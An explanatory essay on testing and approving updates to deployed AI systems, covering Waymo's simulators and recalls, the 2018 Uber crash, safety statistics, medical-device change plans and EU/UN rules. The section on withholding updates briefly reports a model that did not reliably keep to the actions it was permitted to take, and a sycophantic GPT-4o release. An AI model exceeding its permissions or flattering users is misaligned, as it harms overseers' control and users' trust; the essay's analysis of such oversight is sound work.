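The simplest way to test new software is to replay a recorded drive and see what the software would have done. The recording stops being a good guide once the software makes a different decision, because the recorded traffic can't react to it. Suppose a Waymo car braked when another car cut in front of it, and the driver behind slowed down too. If the new software changes lanes instead, the driver behind still slows down, and a car in the next lane may drive straight through the simulated Waymo car, although a real driver would have made room.

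Waymo therefore considers replay alone insufficient and also uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react. The results depend on how realistic those reactions are. Waymo (2026) has also built a simulator on Genie 3, a model trained on a very large collection of videos, to create camera and laser-scanner data for situations its fleet has never encountered. This lets Waymo test more situations, but nobody can compare these simulated scenes with recordings of real ones.

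Waymo uses the Critic so that the Driver is not "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they could share a blind spot. If that model has learned little about deep water, for example, the simulated flood may look wrong and the Critic may approve of driving into it. A separate layer in the car also checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

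### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

The software gave each object it detected a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". To predict where the object would go, it combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. The software needed the earlier positions to work out the object's speed and direction, but whenever the label changed, it ignored the positions recorded under the old label and started again.

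| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
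| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was not moving. It was inconsistent within seconds, even though it had not been updated and nothing had changed except for a slightly different view.

A steadier label would not have been enough, though. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same label long enough to predict her movement, but it wrongly predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, because she was not near a crosswalk, although it might have worked out her path from her movement if the label had persisted.

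There was enough room to stop when the first of these wrong predictions came. The car was then about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, in which time the car would have covered 26 metres and slowed to about 15 metres per second. The rest of the stop would have taken:

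15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

That makes 42 metres in all. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first recognised an emergency, only about 22 metres remained.

The car then held off emergency braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow gradually in that case instead of braking hard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator, whose job was to take over, looked away from the road for five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact.

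The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. A second person or a working backup could have compensated for several weaknesses, including the changing labels. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Better training of the labeling system would have made the problem rarer, but the rule that ignored the pedestrian's earlier path was a design choice that engineers had to change directly.

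### An update that moved cars past school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained the fault in a filing that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

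Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features rely on predictions of what other vehicles are about to do. The release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software makes these predictions. With the new method, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path while the bus still had its lights on or its arm out.

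Earlier releases already had the features that avoid blocking other vehicles, and they had not caused this behaviour. The fault came from combining an old rule with a new prediction method, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it. To anyone who had seen the cars wait correctly before the update, it looked like a negative flip. It is unclear from the filing whether the prediction method was a trained model, so the case is evidence about software updates but not necessarily about machine learning.

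The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. In a filing dated 10 December, it recalled the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles, which already had the correction. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

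Because Waymo controls its fleet centrally, it could install the repair in every car in only 12 days. But the faulty release had been in wide use for about eight weeks, and the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That amounts to some 16 million miles. NHTSA opened its first investigation with that document on 17 October, after a media report from Atlanta, where a Waymo car had driven around the front of a bus while students were getting off. In Austin, the school district described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

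### After the correction

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Texas broadcaster that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By then the Austin school district had already issued its 20th citation, for a violation that happened after the updates, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

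A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus. The car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The correction could not prevent this error because it addressed only a wrong calculation about blocking other vehicles.

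The Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed that bus. People often break this law too, so Waymo could be better than human drivers, as it claims, and still commit many violations.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

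Both statements can be true. The agency's summary does not date the later incidents, so all of them might fall between November and March. The correction could also have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because that period is much longer. For example, if 40 of 100 incidents came in the nine weeks before the correction was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after, the weekly rate would have dropped by almost three quarters. But a lower rate would not prove that the cars had improved, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools were on holiday for part of the time since March. A count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would show whether the correction worked.

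Such a count need not take long. By the rule used for the X-ray audit, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. A fleet of about 3,000 cars would reach that total if each car encountered one bus on average.

### A power cut and a flooded road

In December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights in a day. But the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over.

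A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach a person.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But the fleet as a whole could fail even when each car behaved just as it had in testing. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. A simulator that tests one car at a time would not reveal this problem. Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

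Waymo's flooding recall involved a flaw that predated its recent software updates. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but did not stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The fleet had therefore driven for four years, and most of its total distance, before this event led to a recall.

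Waymo did not have a software correction ready. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on the final remedy in early May. Narrowing the conditions in which the cars drive is a sensible way to restore reliability, since the system only has to work under its stated conditions. But the fleet will also record fewer floods, so the engineers will depend more on simulated ones to train and test the remedy.

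A further recall in June covered 3,871 units because their software could allow a vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

### How many miles would prove it safe?

Suppose that human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving system had the same rate r, the chance that it would drive m miles without any death would be:

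P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

As in the X-ray audit, 95% confidence that the system is no worse requires this chance to be at most 5%:

m = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

With one death, the distance needed to show that a system is safer than human drivers rises to about 435 million miles. Even 200 million miles without a death would be too few, because a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of driving that far without one.

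The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when the software keeps changing. At 2 million miles a week, one release would have to run for more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. The August 2025 release drove about 16 million miles before Waymo corrected it. At the human rate, that distance would produce 0.17 deaths on average, so a record of no deaths was likely whether or not the release was safe.

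A company therefore has to count some of the miles from older releases, and the question is how many. One approach is to assume that an update can raise the death rate by at most a factor k. The old releases must then have shown a rate k times lower than the human one, which requires:

miles needed without a death = k × 275 million

If the update could at worst double the rate, the company would need 550 million miles. But this worst-case factor, k, is an assumption. Simulations can make a small k plausible, but no amount of driving with the old software can prove it.

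The school bus fault shows that a driving record from earlier software can be misleading after an update. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the fault first appeared with the August release. The earlier record was no guide to how the updated cars would handle that manoeuvre, though it may have remained a fair guide to their overall crash rate, since the fault caused no known collisions.

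It makes sense to count miles driven on an old release as evidence for a new one only in situations where both drive the same way. Engineers can check this by running both releases through the same simulated situations. Where the two differ, the company needs new evidence, which it can get faster by testing those situations many times than by waiting for them on the road. The method fails if the simulator leaves out a situation that matters, such as a stopped school bus with another bus behind it.

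### Comparing crash rates

Crashes without deaths are more common, so they give usable numbers sooner. Waymo compares its crashes with those of an average human driver over the same distance in the cities where it operates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) covers more than 170 million miles driven without a human driver, up to December 2025. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories: crashes in which an airbag opened, crashes with any injury, and crashes with a serious injury or worse. According to NPR, outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer.

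A gap this large is unlikely to come from chance, but its exact size depends on how fair the comparison is. Waymo's sensors record its crashes, while the human figures depend on what people report. If drivers leave out minor crashes, the human rate looks too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than stated. Other differences favour Waymo. For example, it can keep its cars off the road when floods are likely, while many people still have to drive to work. The average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

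For a system that changes every few weeks, the comparison's main weakness is that it combines many releases. Suppose the rate of injury crashes is normally 82% below the human rate, but doubles during the 16 million miles driven on a bad release. The reduction over all 170 million miles would fall only from 82% to about 80%, and hardly anyone would notice.

Even when a release's crashes are counted separately, two months of driving can show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but cannot reliably show that it is as safe as the release it replaced. If people have one injury crash per million miles, they would have 16 over the 16 million miles driven in that time, and Waymo's cars would normally have about three. Three crashes would be few enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the release has at most about half the human rate. If a bad release doubled Waymo's usual rate,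 it would have six crashes on average, but a release with the usual rate would also have six or more by chance about 8% of the time.

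## Should a deployed system be frozen or allowed to keep learning?

Because new releases are so hard to check on the road, a cautious company might keep one well-tested version in its cars even as streets, vehicles and traffic laws change. Hospitals face the same choice with diagnostic software. They can keep the tested version, or let the model change and find another way to check it.

### What a locked model offers

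When a model is locked, the version in use is the one that passed the tests. If a hospital measured its sensitivity at 90% on last year's scans, doctors there are still using the version that produced that result. Had the model retrained itself every night since then, the 90% would apply only to an earlier version.

Errors are also easier to trace in a frozen model. If a family asks why the model cleared a patient last March, engineers can rerun the scan with the same parameters and get the same score, apart from rounding. They can do this with a model that learns every night only if they have a copy of its parameters from that day. Users also learn which errors a frozen model tends to make. A radiologist who has noticed that it mistakes old scars for tumours can allow for this, but an update may remove that mistake and introduce one she has never seen.

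However, the test result depended on the patients and scanners as well as the model's parameters, and patients and scanners can still change after the model is locked. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argues that the choice between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks of medical AI. The risks it lists include covariate shift and concept drift, which can affect a locked model as easily as a learning one. The paper calls for continuous monitoring in the different settings where hospitals use a system, since one approval before sale can't cover conditions that arise later.

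They are just as concerned about systems that keep learning. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that small changes to a model's parameters often go unnoticed and can cause costly mistakes. Their argument is a good reason to monitor both frozen and learning systems, but it doesn't settle whether to freeze a model.

### What a frozen rule costs

A frozen model cannot learn from the cases it handles. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a diagnostic model that its maker could retrain as new patients arrived. The frozen first version had a sensitivity of 57.4%, while the retrained versions reached about 95%. Most makers would see a smaller gap, because the first version in this simulation had learned from only about 20 patients with 30 measurements each.

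Repairs to a locked model also come late. Suppose a new scanner lowers the scan model's sensitivity from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 100 ill patients a month. The model then misses ten more patients every month. If the maker needs six months to correct, test and clear a new version, the model misses 60 more patients in that time.

But a learning system can correct itself quickly only if confirmed outcomes arrive quickly, and in medicine they often don't. A nightly update could also learn from a broken sensor's readings, or from records in which the model's own warnings had prevented the illness, before anyone checked the result. And if only the prevalence of a disease has changed, staff can fix the model without continual learning by correcting a single number, the intercept, and leaving the rest locked.

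### Ten small losses

Makers can also update a model in steps and test each new version before release. Even when each test works as intended, small losses can add up over a series of updates. Suppose a regulator lets a maker replace the scan model whenever the new version's sensitivity is at most one percentage point below the current version's. If sensitivity starts at 90%, ten updates that each lose a full point reduce it to 80%, and the model then misses 20 of every 100 ill patients instead of 10.

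Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A new drug can pass a trial if it is not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug can then pass if it is not much worse than the new drug.

A stricter margin would help, but small losses are hard to rule out. Suppose the old and new versions are equally sensitive but disagree about a share d of ill patients. To show with 95% confidence that the new version loses less than a margin m, the maker needs roughly this many ill patients:

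n = d × (1.645 / m)²

If d is 6% and m is one percentage point, n is about 1,600 ill patients. Even with that many, an equally good version would fail the test half the time by chance. At the hospital where 2% of patients are ill, finding that many takes about 80,000 scans.

Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies in simulations that allowed an update to lose up to 5 points in sensitivity or specificity, as long as the other measure improved. In one simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Each update met the rule, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The table gives the final sensitivity in percent for this simulation and two others.

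| Policy | Slowly worsening updates | Updates that improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1 | 95.8 |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 95.6 |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.8 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 | 95.2 |

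Comparing each update only with the current version allowed bio-creep. Comparing it only with the original prevented this but let a worse update replace a better version approved in the meantime. Comparing each update with every version approved so far avoided both problems.

The policy in the last row also limits mistakes due to chance, which add up over many tests. It divides a fixed error budget among the tests so that, on average, at most 0.2 bad updates pass in any 15 rounds. The part of the budget used by a test becomes available again once that test is far enough in the past.

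This caution delays good updates. When the model improved with growing data, average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the strict policy and 92.2% when the regulator approved everything. A company confident in its updates would therefore have reason to object to the policy.

The guarantee also assumes that the patients stay much the same. In another simulation, the ranking of model versions kept changing. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that never changed. Over the whole run the gap was only 2.5 points, so the final figures partly reflect when the simulation stopped. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes the same limit and studies approval methods for shifting data. The limit matters because drift is one of the main reasons to update a model.

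Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic policy can't both approve good updates quickly and control errors indefinitely. They suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a compromise between locking a model and letting it change freely. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a new device. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The table adds invented examples for the scan model.

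| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker plans | Retrain on scans from two new makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release each change | Test on 5,000 new scans, and release only if sensitivity and specificity are both at least 88% |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Fewer missed cases on the new scanners, but possible losses on the old ones, so test both |

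The protocol in this example would not let the maker add a second disease or offer the model for children. It would limit bio-creep, because the 88% floor stays fixed across updates. But a model that had improved to 95% could still slide back to 88%, so the protocol should also compare each update with the best earlier version. Each update also needs to be tested on new scans, because if the maker reuses the same 5,000, it may choose versions that happen to do well on them.

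The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It covers the three main routes to market, including the 510(k) route, where a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), it also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The guidance consists of recommendations, so makers can propose another approach that meets the law.

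Few devices seem to have a plan. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. By 2025, 10.2% of new AI clearances had a plan, according to a figure cited by IntuitionLabs, a technology company. The share of all 1,450 is probably lower, since the first plans date from about 2020. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that calls the low use a "missed opportunity". That may be right, but some makers may have no changes in mind that they could describe precisely enough for a plan.

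One 2026 clearance went to GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. According to Yesil Science's blog post *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), the plan allows the company to update its AI models without a new 510(k) application. The post doesn't list the permitted changes or the tests they must pass, and a hospital would need both to judge the plan. Its title could also mislead readers into thinking that the software learns from each patient by itself, when the post describes updates that the developer validates. The post notes that hospitals now have to trust that validation.

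### When the supplier changes the model

A plan can cover only changes that the maker foresees. Foreseeing them is harder when a device relies on another company's language model. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on such products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

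Generative AI medical devices accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar ones. The FDA is considering testing them in a way that resembles how doctors are assessed, with standard benchmarks followed by checks in more realistic clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists repeated runs, reworded questions and reordered input among the proposed benchmark tests.

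A medical device that uses generative AI can change because its maker updates or retrains it, because the model itself continues to evolve, or because an outside supplier updates the underlying model. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a range of possible controls. For some changes, the maker might only have to record the change in its own quality system. For others, it would need the FDA's permission first.

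Covington notes that the maker must evaluate the finished device, even when another company supplies the model. The maker therefore has to know when that model changes. The FDA suggests using contracts and technical controls to track changes. It is also considering voluntary files in which suppliers could give the agency confidential details about their models. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get medical software cleared, had earlier proposed running the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

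Because outputs normally vary, such a test has to distinguish that variation from the effect of a new model. Suppose the maker runs 500 test cases each night and compares the answers with a fixed reference set. If 3% normally differ, the average is 15 different answers a night, with a standard deviation of about 4. A night with 30 would be a clear sign that the model had changed. The maker would still have to find out whether the new answers were worse. And because the questions are fixed, the test wouldn't show whether the hospital's patients had changed.

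The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for falling performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics also has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals.

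Lenz (2026) is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Under current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative system's performance could drift without any distinct change.

Monitoring also detects failures only after they have affected patients. More uncertainty at approval may be acceptable for a tool that suggests a cream for poison ivy, where mistakes do little harm, but it is much harder to justify for one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for strokes on its own. The FDA's proposed risk rating likewise combines how independently a device acts with how much harm a wrong output could do.

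The comment period ended on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supported this way of rating risk in its comments but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It wanted tests of the specific tasks a device performs instead of claims about general "competency". It also warned against sharp boundaries between risk levels, because makers might design products to stay just below one. It wanted monitoring and other controls to increase gradually with the risk instead.

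Some makers may avoid part of the problem by limiting what the language model decides. Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system whose wording can vary while its underlying protocol stays locked. However, the trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". The two accounts may differ over whether a language model that only conducts the conversation counts as regulated use.

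### European and UN rules

The EU's AI Act also allows planned changes. Under Article 15, providers must ensure that high-risk systems are appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life. If a system continues to learn after sale, providers must also remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles a PCCP, except that an outside body does not always have to approve the planned changes. Providers of many stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, carry out the assessment themselves.

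The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law is in force.

The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle approval law, which draws on UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must check whether it affects a function that the authorities have approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval before releasing it. If an update fails during installation, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect against a faulty update that installs correctly.

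UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant control. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally. The draft would require monitoring once the cars are on the road and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.

The United States doesn't belong to the UN agreement behind these regulations, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator usually acts after a fault appears, as in Waymo's school bus recall.

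### Holding back, staging and reversing an update

A company can also decide not to release an update. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably limit itself to the actions it had permission to take (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI found this problem before release, but it had approved the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without a launch test for sycophancy. Withholding an update works only if the company tests for the fault and is willing to act on the result. Withholding it also leaves customers with the earlier version and any faults it has.

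If the company does release an update, it can start with a small share of users, which is called a canary test. Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a day and a new version has a fault that affects one case in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 100 failures a day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about one. At 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days.

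Releasing an update in stages limits the harm, but someone still has to recognise the failure. Doctors might not discover a missed tumour until long after the update had reached every hospital. The first stage also has to include the conditions that cause the fault. A trial of driving software during the school holidays would reveal little about how it behaves around school buses.

Rolling back an update can stop further harm if the company has kept the previous version ready. But it can't undo decisions that people have already acted on, and it removes the update's improvements. The old version may also no longer suit current conditions. If a hospital bought a new scanner when it installed the update, rolling back would restore a model that was never trained on that scanner's images.

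Version pinning lets a customer keep using one exact version of a supplier's model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for this and for notice of changes. Pinning fixes the model's parameters, but the answers can still change because of server faults, as happened with Claude in 2025, or because a new document is added to a retrieval system. A supplier may eventually stop running the old version, so the contract should give the device maker enough notice to test the replacement.
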